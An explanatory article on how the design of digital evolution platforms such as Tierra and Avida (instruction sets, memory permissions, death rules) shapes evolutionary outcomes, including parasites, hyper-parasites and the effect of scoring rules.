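# How the design of Tierra, Avida and similar platforms shapes what digital evolution finds

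## How Tierra and Avida work

In digital evolution, self-copying computer programs mutate and compete inside a simulated computer. Biologists use these programs for experiments on evolution that would take too long, or need too much control, with living things, and engineers use them to look for new algorithms. Each program is a digital organism, and its sequence of instructions is its genome. The simulated processor executes the genome, and the organism's offspring inherit it. Copying errors supply variation. Memory and processor time are scarce, so programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

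In digital evolution, the organisms copy themselves, so a mutation can change how copying works, and any way of leaving descendants counts as success. In most other evolutionary software, a programmer writes a scoring rule, and the simulator copies the candidates that score best.

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, designed Tierra in 1989. He explained in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that he wanted it because biology has only one example of life to study. All life on Earth presumably belongs to a single family tree, so nobody can tell which of its features any life would have and which are accidents of its history. Ray proposed to evolve a second example in a computer and compare the two to learn "what is general and what is peculiar in biology".

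The second case, however, was designed by a person, who wrote both the simulated machine and the language in which the digital organisms exist. Together these are the organisms' substrate. A design variable is any choice that the experimenter could have made differently, either in the substrate or in the settings of a particular run. A result may depend as much on one of these choices as on evolution, so Ray's question about life on Earth also applies to Tierra: which features of its results are general, and which are peculiar to Tierra?

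### A simulated processor and one life cycle

A processor executes one instruction at a time, and its instruction pointer holds the address of the next one. Its registers each hold one number, and its stack is a pile of numbers in which the program can reach only the top one. The processor fetches the instruction at the pointer's address, decodes it, executes it and moves the pointer forward one place, unless the instruction was a jump, which moves the pointer to another address. A simulated processor does all this in software. In Tierra, every organism has its own simulated processor, with four registers, an error flag, a stack of ten numbers and an instruction pointer. The real computer runs the organisms in turn and gives each a time slice, which is the number of instructions it may execute before the next organism runs.

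Ray simulated the machine for practical reasons. Programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses that are hard to remove, whereas the host computer handles a Tierra organism only as data. Also, almost any random change to a working program in real machine code breaks it, but a simulated machine can have a language that tolerates mutation better.

A run starts from an ancestor, a hand-written program that can copy itself and, in Tierra, do nothing else. Ray's ancestor has 80 instructions. It may sit anywhere in memory, so it first has to locate itself, using markers in its own code. These markers, called templates, are sequences of two no-op instructions, written here as 0 and 1, which do nothing by themselves. The template 1111 marks the ancestor's beginning and 1110 marks its end. When the program executes a search instruction followed by 0000, the system looks for the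 complementary template, 1111, and puts its address in a register.

1. The program measures itself. It finds the address of its beginning and the address of its end, subtracts one from the other and gets 80.
2. It allocates memory. The operating system reserves a block of 80 places for the daughter and puts the block's address in a register.
3. It copies. A loop moves one instruction from mother to daughter, lowers a counter by one and tests whether the counter has reached zero. If it has not, the loop moves both addresses on by one place and starts again.
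4. It divides. The mother loses the right to write in the daughter's block, and the daughter gets a processor of its own and starts the same cycle. The mother, which already has its measurements, goes straight back to allocating memory.

The first replication takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. Each pass through the copy loop executes ten instructions, so the loop accounts for close to 800 of the total. A shorter genome or a loop with less overhead makes reproduction faster, and a population can evolve both improvements even though no one specified them as goals.

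### Tierra

All Tierra organisms share one block of memory, which Ray called the soup. In most of his early work it held about 60,000 instructions. A run starts with a single ancestor, whose descendants fill the soup to the usual limit of 80 per cent by the time the system has executed about 400,000 instructions. There are then about 375 organisms, and a routine called the reaper begins to remove old and error-prone ones to make room.

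The operating system stops organisms from overwriting each other's code but lets them read and execute it. That access made possible the finding for which Tierra became known, the appearance of parasites. These are short programs that lack copying code and run a neighbour's instead.

Tierra sets its organisms no task. In fact the original machine left no room for one, because its language had no instructions for taking in data or putting it out. Ray (1998), in *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator*, listed this among several faults and called the original machine very poorly designed, apart from the features that make it evolvable. He kept it available for historical reasons and added three further instruction sets in August 1992. (An instruction set is the list of basic commands from which an organism's program is built.)

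### Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. They kept Tierra's central idea but changed how the organisms are arranged. Tierra was hard to spread over several processors because any organism in the soup could affect any other. Adami and Brown's *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, the first paper on Avida, describes a grid instead, in which each cell holds one organism with its own memory. A newborn program displaces an organism close to its parent, so a successful variant spreads from cell to cell.

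The second change was to give organisms a task. Avida organisms can read numbers from their environment and write numbers back. The experimenter chooses which outputs raise an organism's merit, a number that sets its share of processor time. Adami and Brown rewarded programs for adding two integers. In later versions the usual tasks are logic operations, which combine numbers bit by bit. AND, for example, gives a 1 wherever both inputs have a 1. The only logic operation in the default language is NAND, which gives the opposite of AND at every bit, so organisms have to build the other operations out of NANDs.

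*Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (Bryson and Ofria, 2013) describes Avida's default virtual machine. Organisms reproduce much as they do in Tierra, except that they can skip measuring their own genomes. An organism allocates memory and starts copying itself, using one instruction to test whether the stretch it just copied matches a given template. It divides once it has copied the template at the end of its genome. Avida counts time in updates, and living organisms execute an average of 30 instructions each per update. The number of generations per update varies widely. In Bryson and Ofria's experiments, runs of 100,000 updates spanned from about 500 to about 100,000 generations, depending on how elaborate the organisms had become.

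Avida became known for evolving complex features from an ancestor that could only copy itself, and for populations in which several specialists coexist. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* describes it as the most widely used software in the field, so much of what researchers believe about digital evolution depends on one family of machines.

The table compares Tierra, as Ray first described it, with Avida under the settings Bryson and Ofria used. The Avida ancestor and offspring placement follow the defaults in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*.

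| Design variable | Tierra | Avida |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | 32 instructions | 26 instructions |
| Processor | Four registers, one stack, one instruction pointer | Three registers, two stacks, four pointers called heads |
| Templates | Two kinds of no-op; a search can reach into other organisms' code | Three kinds of no-op; a search covers the organism's own genome |
| Ancestor | 80 instructions, 48 of them no-ops | 100 instructions, about 15 of them for replication and the rest no-ops |
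| Memory | One shared soup of about 60,000 instructions; others may read and execute an organism's code but not overwrite it | A separate circular memory for each organism |
| Limit on population | Share of the soup in use, usually 80 per cent | Number of cells, 3,600 |
| Death | The reaper removes organisms from a single queue, with age and errors counting against them | A newborn replaces the occupant of the cell where it lands |
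| Processor time | Time slices of constant size, or scaled to genome size | Shares in proportion to merit |
| External reward | None | Faster processing for nine logic operations |
| Mutation | Flipped bits, during copying and at random in the soup; instructions that occasionally misfire | Substitution, insertion or deletion of single instructions at division |
| Layout | A line of memory addresses | A 60 × 60 grid whose opposite edges join; offspring land in one of eight neighbouring cells |

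### Seed, setting and substrate

Two runs of digital evolution can differ because of the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so determines which mutations occur where. Ray repeated a Tierra run, changing only the seed. Genomes in every run shrank until they reached a minimum length that longer running did not reduce, but that minimum was 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others. Experimenters therefore make many replicate runs, with the same settings but different seeds. Bryson and Ofria made 200 for each combination of machine and environment.

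Settings may also differ between experiments on the same platform. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* used Avida with offspring placed next to the parent and an average of 0.85 mutations per genome per generation. Bryson and Ofria's rates work out to about 0.35 for a genome of 100 instructions. *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* let offspring land in any of the 3,600 cells, which removed neighbourhoods. Saying only that a study "used Avida" leaves out these differences. Settings are at least easy to vary one at a time without changing the simulated machine.

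Finally, the substrate itself may differ. Moving from Tierra to Avida changes it, and so does loading a new instruction set into either one, because the instruction set is part of the substrate. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, a different instruction set can markedly change how a population behaves, especially its robustness to mutation and its evolvability (how readily it produces and spreads improved variants).

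In an early comparison, Adami and Brown measured how long genotypes (exact genome sequences) survived on the two platforms. On both, the number of genotypes of age τ fell roughly as τ to the power −D, with a cut-off at high ages, so a larger D means that fewer genotypes grow old. They estimated D at 1.6 for Tierra, from 184,767 genotypes in 40 runs, and at 1.14 for Avida, from 121,703 genotypes in 20 runs. They attributed the difference to geography, because Tierra's single reaper queue lets one successful variant push out organisms everywhere at once, while on Avida's grid the variant spreads slowly and older lineages have time to incorporate its advance or improve on their own.

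That is plausible, but the comparison cannot settle it, because the arrangement of memory, the rule for choosing which organism dies and the way of allocating time slices all changed along with the geography. The Tierra runs also had a smaller population and a lower mutation rate, which may not matter much, since Adami and Brown found that D depended on neither. Tierra left short-lived genotypes out of its records, so they regarded 1.6 as a lower limit. The results support the conclusion that the substrate made a difference, but identifying which design variable was responsible would require an experiment that changed only one.

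The substrate is a bigger concern than the random seed or the settings when we generalize from digital evolution. Chance makes replicate runs differ, and more runs will average it out. A bias in the substrate is the same in every run, so more replicates only measure it more precisely. Suppose a biologist finds that parasites help to keep a population diverse in a soup where any program may execute another program's code. More runs in that soup can't show whether the finding holds for evolving populations in general.

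Ray acknowledged that he did not know which features of his design were essential, because his first ancestor, in the first instruction set he designed, had worked at the first attempt. He also noted that he was a trained ecologist and had found ecology in the soup; a biologist with different training might have noticed other things.

Ray built some of Tierra's resemblance to life on Earth into its design, so it was not quite the independent second case that his comparison called for. He chose an instruction set of the same order of size as the genetic code, modelled the templates on the way molecules with complementary shapes find each other, and protected each organism's memory by analogy with a cell membrane. To allow comparison with Tierra, Adami and Brown gave the first version of Avida a processor and an instruction set similar to one of Ray's, so a result that appears on both platforms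 may come from what their designs share.

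## Instruction sets

An experimenter can load a new instruction set into Tierra or Avida and leave most of the simulated machine alone. This makes it one of the easier parts of the substrate to test, and researchers have tested it since the early 1990s. They began because nobody had managed to make programs written in ordinary machine code evolve.

### Why ordinary machine code breaks

In ordinary machine code, a single instruction, such as "jump to address 4,712", combines an operation with its operands, the numbers or addresses it works on. A random change can easily ruin such a program. A flipped bit in the address sends the processor to the wrong place. An extra instruction near the start shifts the rest of the program along by one, so jumps to fixed addresses further on land one place early. Some bit patterns may also correspond to no valid instruction, so a mutation can crash the machine.

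While designing Tierra, Ray compared the machine language of Intel's 80X86 processors with the genetic code, and in *The Genetic Language* (1995) he described the machine language as much larger. DNA has 64 three-letter words, which stand for 20 amino acids. Machine instructions are generally 16 to 32 bits long, which allows tens of thousands to billions of patterns, although the processor has at most a few hundred operations. Most of the extra patterns come from numbers embedded in the instructions. Ray reasoned that a random swap among 64 words is more likely to produce something meaningful than one among billions.

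Some languages are much larger by this count than they look. *The Tierran Language*, also by Ray, gives the example of redcode, the language of Core War, a game in which programs written by people fight in a shared memory. Some versions of redcode have only ten operations, but most of these carry one or two operands, and each operand has four addressing modes and a number. Ray counted every combination as a separate instruction because a mutation can alter any of these parts.

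Ray's own language has 32 instructions, one for each pattern of five bits, so every mutation produces a valid instruction. If an instruction can't be carried out where it appears, the processor skips it and at most sets an error flag. Instructions operate on the registers and the stack and contain no numbers, so a program that needs a particular number has to build it. To make 5, for instance, it sets a register to zero, flips the lowest bit (1), shifts left twice (4) and flips the lowest bit again (5).

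Tierra's instructions contain no numeric addresses, so Tierra uses templates to mark jump destinations. The processor searches outward from the jump in both directions for the nearest complementary template, up to a set distance, and ignores the jump if it finds none. Inserting an instruction does little harm to jumps because the destination template moves with the code it marks.

Ray had no data to support the argument about size. He had also removed the numbers and added the templates at the same time, so the language's success could not show which change had helped.

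### Testing redcode in Avida

Some earlier evidence pointed the other way. In Coreworld, a system that Steen Rasmussen and colleagues described in 1990, self-copying programs written in redcode died out even at tiny rates of copying error. In *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* (2002), Ofria, Adami and Collier ran a version of redcode in Avida, where a broken program cannot overwrite its neighbours. The populations survived but hardly evolved. More than 99.7 per cent of the mutations that affected executed code were harmful, and nearly all the others made no difference. No beneficial mutation appeared after the first 70 generations in any of the 100 trials, each of which ran for at least 2,000 generations.

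The hand-written ancestor that Ofria and colleagues used for Avida's own language was almost as fragile as the redcode organisms, so the 99.7 per cent figure is less telling than it seems. Only 0.5 per cent of the ancestor's possible single mutations did no harm, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the redcode count leaves out mutations in code that never runs. The difference is that Avida's organisms became less fragile as they evolved, whereas the redcode organisms stayed about as fragile as before. Edlund and Adami, in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, found that when digital organisms adapted to a high mutation rate, the share of mutations with no effect often rose as high as 30 per cent.

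The test shows that a language can work well for writing programs but be nearly useless for evolving them. It cannot show that the operands caused Redcode's poor result, because Redcode differs from Avida's language in other ways too.

### Four languages in Tierra

Ray (1995) admitted in *Instruction Set #1* that he designed his original instruction set only to run a single program, the ancestor. In the summer of 1992 he met several computer scientists at the Santa Fe Institute to improve the set. According to *Four Artificial Worlds*, they could not agree and produced three proposals, one from Kurt Thearling of Thinking Machines, one from Walter Tackett of Hughes Aircraft and one from Ray himself. Ray built all three.

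The new sets all added features to the original, such as input and output, and differed mainly in how a program moves numbers between registers. *Evolution, Complexity, Entropy, and Artificial Reality* (Ray, 1994) compared all four sets using versions of the same ancestor, with eight runs for each new set and four for the original. Tierra rewards only copying, so Ray measured progress by how far the programs shrank. The table combines his descriptions of the languages with the results in *Evolutionary Patterns in Four Different Worlds*.

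| Set | How numbers move between registers | Length of ancestor | Smallest program in each run | Average as share of ancestor | Generations to final plateau | Pattern of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | Two direct moves; otherwise through the stack | 73 | 22 to 27 | 35% | Up to 600 | Gradual, with occasional jumps |
| 2 (Thearling) | Directly or through the stack, with a second set of registers selecting which ones to use | 94 | 54 to 60 | 60% | About 1,000 | Gradual, no jumps |
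| 3 (Ray) | By rotating and exchanging values, as on Hewlett-Packard calculators | 93 | 34 to 54 | 48% | About 1,000 | Gradual, no jumps |
| 4 (Tackett) | Only through the stack | 82 | 23 to 43 | 34% | About 350 to 2,000 | Standstill broken by jumps |

Chance explains part of the spread. Within set 3, one run shrank its program to 34 instructions, while two others stopped at 54. But the shortest final program in set 2 was longer than the longest in set 1 or set 4, so the instruction set mattered too.

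The percentages are hard to interpret because each language has its own shortest possible self-copying program, and nobody knows what it is. If copying takes more instructions in set 2, its programs had less to trim, and 60 per cent could be close to the best evolution could do there. The figure would then be a poor measure of how readily populations improve in that language.

This objection does not apply to the last column of the table, which is the more troubling result for a biologist. Palaeontologists have long argued over whether species change gradually or stay the same for long periods and then change abruptly, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. Someone running Tierra would have seen gradual change throughout with set 3, but punctuated equilibrium and no clear sign of gradual change with set 4.

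The language also affected how hard it was to evolve a particular improvement. Programs in Tierra sometimes evolved to copy two or three instructions on each pass through the copy loop, so they didn't have to test the counter and jump back after every instruction. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. *Complex Structures*, another part of Ray's study, points out that in set 4 the working part of the loop is only two instructions long, so duplicating it is not very difficult. In set 1 it is four instructions long, and in one lineage it had grown to five before the organism came to contain three copies of it. The instructions were in a different order in each copy, so no single mutation had duplicated the whole sequence. A researcher who counted unrolled loops as a sign of complexity would be counting something much harder to evolve in set 1 than in set 4.

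As Ray acknowledged, these runs could not show which feature of a language caused which difference, because the languages differed in many small ways. For example, the instruction that adds one to a number acts on a different register in each of the new sets.

### How programs measure their own length

Ofria and colleagues came closer to isolating single features. Besides the redcode test, they compared five languages in Avida, running each one 100 times for 50,000 updates with populations of 3,600 organisms. Organisms received extra processor time for performing logic operations on up to three numbers.

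- The standard set had 28 instructions, including three no-ops called A, B and C. A search looked for the complement of a template, so A matched B, B matched C and C matched A.
- The direct-matching set had the same 28 instructions, but a template matched an identical copy of itself.
- The third set had no no-ops, and therefore no templates. A program jumped by a distance held in a register, and the ancestor had its own length written into its code.
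- The fourth set added one instruction to the standard set, which gave the organism the length of its genome.
- The fifth set had 84 instructions, most of them variants of the standard ones, and offered no new abilities.

Ofria and colleagues also measured mutational robustness, the fraction of single mutations that do not harm the organism, by testing every possible single substitution in the most common organism at the end of each run. In a language with D instructions, each instruction in the genome can change into any of the D − 1 others, so a genome ℓ instructions long has (D − 1) × ℓ possible single substitutions. A genome of 100 instructions in the standard set has 2,700.

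The standard and direct-matching sets differ only in the matching rule, so any consistent difference between them must come from it. The rule turned out to affect whether genomes could go on changing length:

1. The ancestor measures itself much as Tierra's does, by searching for the template that marks its end.
2. The program needs two pairs of patterns, one for finding its end and one for its copy loop. Under complementary matching the two members of a pair differ, so the program has to keep four patterns intact. Under direct matching they are the same, so two will do.
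3. Mutations sometimes alter the program so that the search for the end finds the copy loop instead. The organism can still get the right length by accident, typically by doubling the number it finds.
4. This shortcut can take far fewer instructions than the ancestor's method. Its owners copy themselves faster, and it spreads.
5. The shortcut works for one length only. Suppose that a genome has 100 instructions and its copy loop starts at 50. If a mutation inserts an instruction after that point, the organism still doubles 50, reserves 100 places and leaves its last instruction out of its offspring.

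From then on the lineage is locked in, because its length can change only if several instructions change together. That is a serious handicap in Avida, where new functions usually need new code. (The mutations that insert and delete code are a design variable of their own.)

Within 2,000 updates, when few organisms had yet evolved any logic operations, 44.5 per cent of the runs with complementary matching had locked in, against 3 per cent with direct matching. By 20,000 updates the figures were 72.5 and 58 per cent. (The paper does not explain how 100 runs could produce half-percentages.) The early lock-ins seem to explain most of the difference in performance. When Ofria and colleagues left them out, average final fitness was 74.76 under complementary matching and 63.13 under direct matching, a difference that was not statistically significant. Leaving out those runs favours the standard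 set, so the comparison supports their explanation but does not prove it.

The other three languages support the idea that length matters. In the set without templates, genomes rarely changed length and the populations adapted poorly, which reminded Ofria and colleagues of redcode. When organisms could get their length from a single instruction, the final organisms in 96 of 100 runs did so, and these populations had an early advantage in evolving logic operations. They also shed unneeded code, which left them less robust to mutation in the later stages.

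Fitness was lower in the 84-instruction language, which fits Ray's suspicion about size. With more instructions, a random substitution is less likely to introduce a useful one. But 84 is far fewer than the billions of patterns in ordinary machine code, and organisms still evolved in the 84-instruction language.

### Twenty-five changes and seven tasks

Bryson and Ofria ran a much larger search for better languages, using the later version of Avida in which organisms no longer have to measure themselves. They tested 25 modified machines in seven environments, with 200 runs for each pairing, or about 35,000 runs in all. After trying one kind of change, they picked a version to keep and built the next change on it.

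Bryson and Ofria scored a population by its task success, which is 1 if every organism performs every rewarded task perfectly and 0 if none performs any. Two changes raised this score in most environments. One made arguments more flexible. In the default language, a no-op placed after an instruction can change which register the instruction uses, but only one no-op counts. An addition normally adds register C to register B and leaves the result in B. With flexible arguments, three no-ops after the instruction can specify all three registers, so a program can, for example, add B to C and put the result in A.

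The other helpful change Bryson and Ofria made was to split the input and output instruction in two. The default instruction outputs the number in a register and replaces it with a new one from the environment. By the time they split it, their language already had flexible arguments, six registers instead of three and a new system of labels, so the two columns of results below start from different baselines. The figures are medians.

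| Rewarded behaviour | Default → flexible arguments | Combined → separate input and output |
|---|---|---|
| Nine logic operations | 0.829 → 0.936 | 0.930 → 0.940 |
| 77 logic operations | 0.176 → 0.505 | 0.559 → 0.678 |
| Producing twelve particular numbers | 0.145 → 0.148 | 0.145 → 0.148 |
| Producing the Fibonacci sequence | 0.206 → 0.297 | 0.384 → 0.449 |
| Sorting ten numbers | 0.00013 → 0.00016 | 0.00016 → 0 |
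| Nine logic operations, with limited resources | 0.909 → 0.927 | 0.926 → 0.931 |
| Following a marked path | 0.0040 → 0.0040 | 0.0066 → 0.0040 |

Most of the other changes had little effect. Seventeen of the 25 machines, including all those with extra registers, new labels or new search instructions, showed no general trend towards better or worse results, though there were exceptions in particular environments. Median success at producing the twelve numbers was about half as high with 12 or 16 registers as with three. Whether an instruction helps can depend on what the experimenter rewards. A group of conditional jumps improved results in three environments, including the path-following task, but cut median fitness by about 14 per cent in the environment with 77 logic operations.

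The sorting task was the only case in which one small change did major damage. When Bryson and Ofria separated input from output, median task success fell to zero and stayed there through all the later modifications, and typical fitness fell by about 40 per cent.

Their explanation is that the organisms had never been sorting. The environment supplied ten random numbers and gave partial credit for a partly sorted list. Random numbers occasionally arrive in roughly the right order, so an organism could earn a reward by returning them unchanged. With the combined instruction, a single mutation could produce this behavior. If the instruction landed in the part of the genome that handles copying, the organism would execute it repeatedly, each time outputting the last number and taking in the next. With separate instructions, an organism needed two coordinated mutations and twice as many steps.

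Bryson and Ofria called this the most likely explanation and did not report a direct test of it, but it fits the scores. Even before the collapse, the typical population achieved less than 0.02 per cent of what was possible, so it had no real sorting ability to lose. A hand-written organism could sort in the default language, but it needed nearly every place in both stacks. If the explanation is right, the older language's small advantage at sorting came from an unintended feature of the scoring. An experimenter who compared the two languages by fitness alone would have concluded that combined input and output is better for evolving sorting programs.

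### Deliberately poor instruction sets

Bryson and Ofria were surprised by how little most of their changes mattered, but acknowledged that they had chosen changes they expected to help. Bryson had already run the opposite experiment in *The Evolutionary Potential of Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* (2012), with Ofria as co-author of the original paper. He deliberately made Avida's default set of 26 instructions worse, again with 200 runs in each of the seven environments.

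One set of changes added a poison instruction, which slowed an organism by 0.3, 1 or 3 per cent each time it was executed. Bryson suspected that the mildest poison might do the most damage in the long run, because it could build up in genomes unnoticed. A harsher language included an instruction that killed any organism that executed it. None of these additions made a significant difference in any environment.

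This is less surprising given that one new instruction in a set of 27 turns up in only about 4 per cent of random substitutions. Most changes to working code do harm anyway, so a few more lethal ones add little to the total harm, and selection quickly removes the organisms that carry them.

Useless instructions hindered evolution more than deadly ones did when there were enough of them. Bryson added 1, 3, 10 or 30 copies of an instruction that does nothing. One or three copies had no clear effect. With 30, more than half of all random substitutions produced the useless instruction, so useful mutations became correspondingly rare. Populations evolved about one fewer of the nine logic operations, and median success on the 77 operations fell from 0.207 to 0.114. They were still improving when the runs ended, but more slowly.

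The padding had one unexpected benefit. When Bryson moved organisms that had evolved to produce the Fibonacci sequence into the environment with nine logic operations, those from the heavily padded language adapted better than those from the default one, perhaps because useless instructions had kept the working parts of their genomes loosely connected. When organisms were moved from logic to Fibonacci, those from the padded language did slightly worse.

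### How far the language matters

In these experiments, evolution coped better with harmful additions to a language than with problems that ran through the whole language. Bryson's results are the best evidence that evolution can cope with almost any language, because he chose his changes to do harm, whereas other experimenters may have tested only promising ideas. But all his poor languages kept the 26 default instructions and added something, and a population can avoid an extra instruction. Evolution nearly stopped or went badly in the two cases where the population could not avoid the problem, which were the numbers embedded in redcode and the lack of any templates.

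Even changes that look small can't be judged in isolation. The matching rule made a large difference in 2002, but when Bryson and Ofria compared complementary and direct matching again in the later version of Avida, they found no consistent effect. This is probably because organisms in the later version do not measure their own length, so a bad search can no longer lock them into a particular length. If so, the matching rule mattered only because of how the rest of the machine worked, and a test on one machine cannot show that the rule will be harmless on another.

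The tolerance also depends on how long the experiment runs and how hard the task is. Bryson ran six of the languages for 500,000 updates, five times as long as in the main experiments, with 50 runs for each pairing of language and environment. On the nine logic operations, every run in every language reached half the maximum score. On the 77 operations, only 16 of the 50 runs in the default language did so, compared with 40 in the language with the most modifications. Among the runs that reached that score, the median time was 201,700 updates in the default language and 24,500 in the most modified one. An experimenter who stopped at 100,000 updates might have concluded that the default organisms could not evolve these abilities, when some of them only needed more time.

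Bryson and Ofria measured how well organisms performed at the end of a run, but two languages can produce equally capable organisms by quite different routes, and biologists often want to study the route. In Tierra, Ray saw steady change in one language and long standstills broken by sudden jumps in another. The two languages differed mainly in how a program moved numbers between registers.

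## Memory protection and death

The instruction set determines which operations an organism can perform, while separate rules in the operating system determine whose memory it can perform them on and which organism dies when there is no room for another. Ray expected Tierra's operating system and instruction set together to "determine the topology of possible interactions between individuals", including whether one organism could prey on another, live off it or help it.

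### Three sets of permissions

A program can write over another program's memory, read it, or execute the code in it. A designer can allow or forbid each of these actions separately.

If the designer lets programs write anywhere in memory, the population may not survive. Ofria and colleagues warn that a single broken program can overwrite parts of hundreds of others before it dies, and that this eventually drives the whole population extinct. They credit memory protection with the survival of their redcode populations in Avida.

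Tierra lets organisms read and execute each other's code but not write over it. An organism may write in at most two blocks of memory, the one it was born in and the one it has allocated for its daughter. In the 1998 manual, Ray encodes the rule as the sum of the values for whatever the experimenter forbids: 1 for executing, 2 for writing and 4 for reading. The manual's sample settings use 2 for memory that belongs to another organism and 0 for free memory. The reaper leaves the code of dead organisms in place, so living organisms can execute it too.

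Avida isolates its organisms completely by default. Ofria and colleagues point out that this rules out parasites like Tierra's unless the experimenter loads an instruction set that allows them.

### How one bit flip makes a parasite

Tierra's ancestor keeps its copying code in a separate procedure. The template 1100 marks the start of this procedure, and 1110 marks the end of the genome. The two templates differ in one bit, at instruction 42 (Ray numbered from 0), and a parasite can arise when that bit mutates.

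1. A mutation flips that bit, so the template in front of the copy procedure becomes 1110.
2. The mutant searches forward for the end of its genome and finds the altered template first. It calculates its length as 45 instead of 80 and allocates 45 places for its daughter.
3. It calls the copy procedure. It no longer has a 1100 template of its own, so the search continues into its neighbours' code. Ray generally let searches reach 200 to 400 instructions.
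4. If there is a copy procedure within that distance, the mutant's processor executes it. The processor's registers still hold the mutant's own address and the number 45, so the neighbour's code copies the first 45 instructions of the mutant.
5. The daughter can measure itself, allocate memory and divide, but it has no copy procedure. It reproduces by running a neighbour's, just as its mother did.

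The manual includes a snapshot of a parasite partway through copying itself. The parasite's instruction pointer is 23 places before the start of its own block, in another organism's code. The parasite has seven instructions left to copy, and its stack holds the address in its own code where it will return.

The parasite never writes outside its own two blocks. It only needs to search a neighbour's code and execute it. The host loses nothing directly, but it now competes with a program that has a shorter genome, which is an advantage under settings that favour small programs. The most direct test of how much depends on permission to execute a neighbour's code would be to change the memory protection setting from 2 to 3. The processor could then no longer execute the neighbour's procedure, and this kind of parasite should disappear.

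Parasites appear quickly when organisms can execute each other's code. Ray typically saw them within the first few million instructions of a run, and a sample log in his manual records 14 adults of the 45-instruction type soon after four million. This is partly because of how he wrote the ancestor, which he originally used to debug the simulator. Its templates for the end of the genome and the start of the copy procedure differed by only one bit, so a single bit flip could turn one into the other.

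Parasites also added variation. Ray found that once a community was complex enough, evolution continued even without mutations, because parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between organisms. He had not worked out the mechanism, but suspected that parasites could not distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code. To study ecology without evolution, he had to turn off mutation and require every offspring to match its parent.

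### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Some organisms of 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this immunity. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Ray tested fourteen other parasites of the same length against the resistant type, and all failed.

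Hyper-parasites exploit a parasite's need to send its instruction pointer into another organism's code. In a hyper-parasite, the copy procedure jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning to the caller. The loop measures the hyper-parasite again and puts its address and length in the visiting parasite's registers, so from then on the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite. The processor needs permission to read the hyper-parasite's block as well as execute it, because it now has to copy instructions from there.

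Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. This population was then taken over by 61-instruction organisms that could copy themselves only in groups. To start measuring itself, such an organism jumps to a template at the end of its genome rather than the beginning. If a similar organism sits just before it in memory, the jump lands near the end of that neighbour, and execution continues from there into the start of the first organism. This works only if an organism is allowed to execute its neighbour's code, even if just a few instructions of it.

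Ray's manual describes a second group-living type that needs only the ability to search across the boundary. It searches for a template that forms only where the tail of one organism meets the head of the next. These organisms have to touch exactly, whereas the other type tolerates a gap, and Ray was not surprised that the more tolerant type won.

Finally, cheaters 27 instructions long invaded. A cheater lies between two group-living organisms and catches the instruction pointer as it passes. It puts its own address and length in the registers, then sends the pointer past the point where the next organism would have measured itself. That organism's processor then copies the cheater. Like hyper-parasites, cheaters need permission both to execute and to read.

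There is much less evidence for this sequence than for the first parasites. According to the 1998 manual, only one run, of a billion instructions, had been analyzed in enough detail to reveal it. One run can't show whether hyper-parasites usually follow parasites, or whether groups usually follow hyper-parasites.

When programs can execute each other's code, they can cooperate as well as exploit each other. Ray cut the ancestor by hand into two programs, each with part of the copying code. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. He did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved on their own.

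Tierra therefore shows what selection can do when programs can execute each other's code, but not that parasites arise wherever programs copy themselves. In Avida's default setup, a daughter program born without copying code cannot run another program's, so it leaves no offspring.

### The reaper's list of errors

Tierra's reaper kills the organism at the top of its queue. A newborn joins at the bottom and rises as those above it die, so the risk of death generally increases with age. An organism also moves up one place each time it executes an instruction that produces an error, unless the organism ahead has made more errors. It moves down one place when it succeeds with either of two instructions that are hard to execute without an error, provided it has made no more errors than the organism below.

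The designer decides what counts as an error. In Tierra, a failed search for a template counts, which strongly affects parasites. When hosts become scarce, parasites search for a copy procedure and find none within reach. They would fail to reproduce under any rule of death, but they also accumulate errors and die sooner. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey. Ray compared these cycles to the standard equations for natural populations, but the arbitrary penalty for failed searches probably helps shape them.

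A program can evolve despite the penalty for errors. The smallest self-copying program that evolved, 22 instructions long, contains a divide instruction that fails the first time the program executes it. The failure counts as one error, but the program completes its first replication after executing 146 instructions, compared with 839 for the ancestor.

Ray later made the reaper's rule adjustable. With the sample settings in his manual, the reaper removes the oldest organism within a certain distance instead of following the queue.

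Avida has no equivalent penalty under its usual settings. A newborn replaces the occupant of a neighbouring cell, regardless of how well that occupant has been running. Errors hurt an organism by slowing it down, which makes it more likely to be replaced before it reproduces. In Tierra, two programs that reproduce equally fast can still have different lifespans, because one makes more of the errors that the designer chose to penalize.

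### Parasites built into Avida

In *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity in Digital Organisms*, Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011) added parasites to Avida by writing new rules rather than simply opening up the organisms' memory. Under these rules, a parasite executes an inject instruction instead of dividing, and its offspring tries to enter the organism in a randomly chosen cell. If it succeeds, it runs inside the host as a second thread, a separate sequence of execution that uses the host's processor time.

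The resulting parasites have little in common with Tierra's except the name.

| | Tierra | Avida |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mutation of the ancestor | Researchers add 400 parasites early in the run |
| Copying code | Runs the host's | Has its own |
| What the parasite takes | The use of the host's code | 80 per cent of the host's processor time |
| Direct harm to the host | None | Severe |
| Condition for success | A copy procedure within the search limit | A logic operation in common with a host that has no parasite yet |

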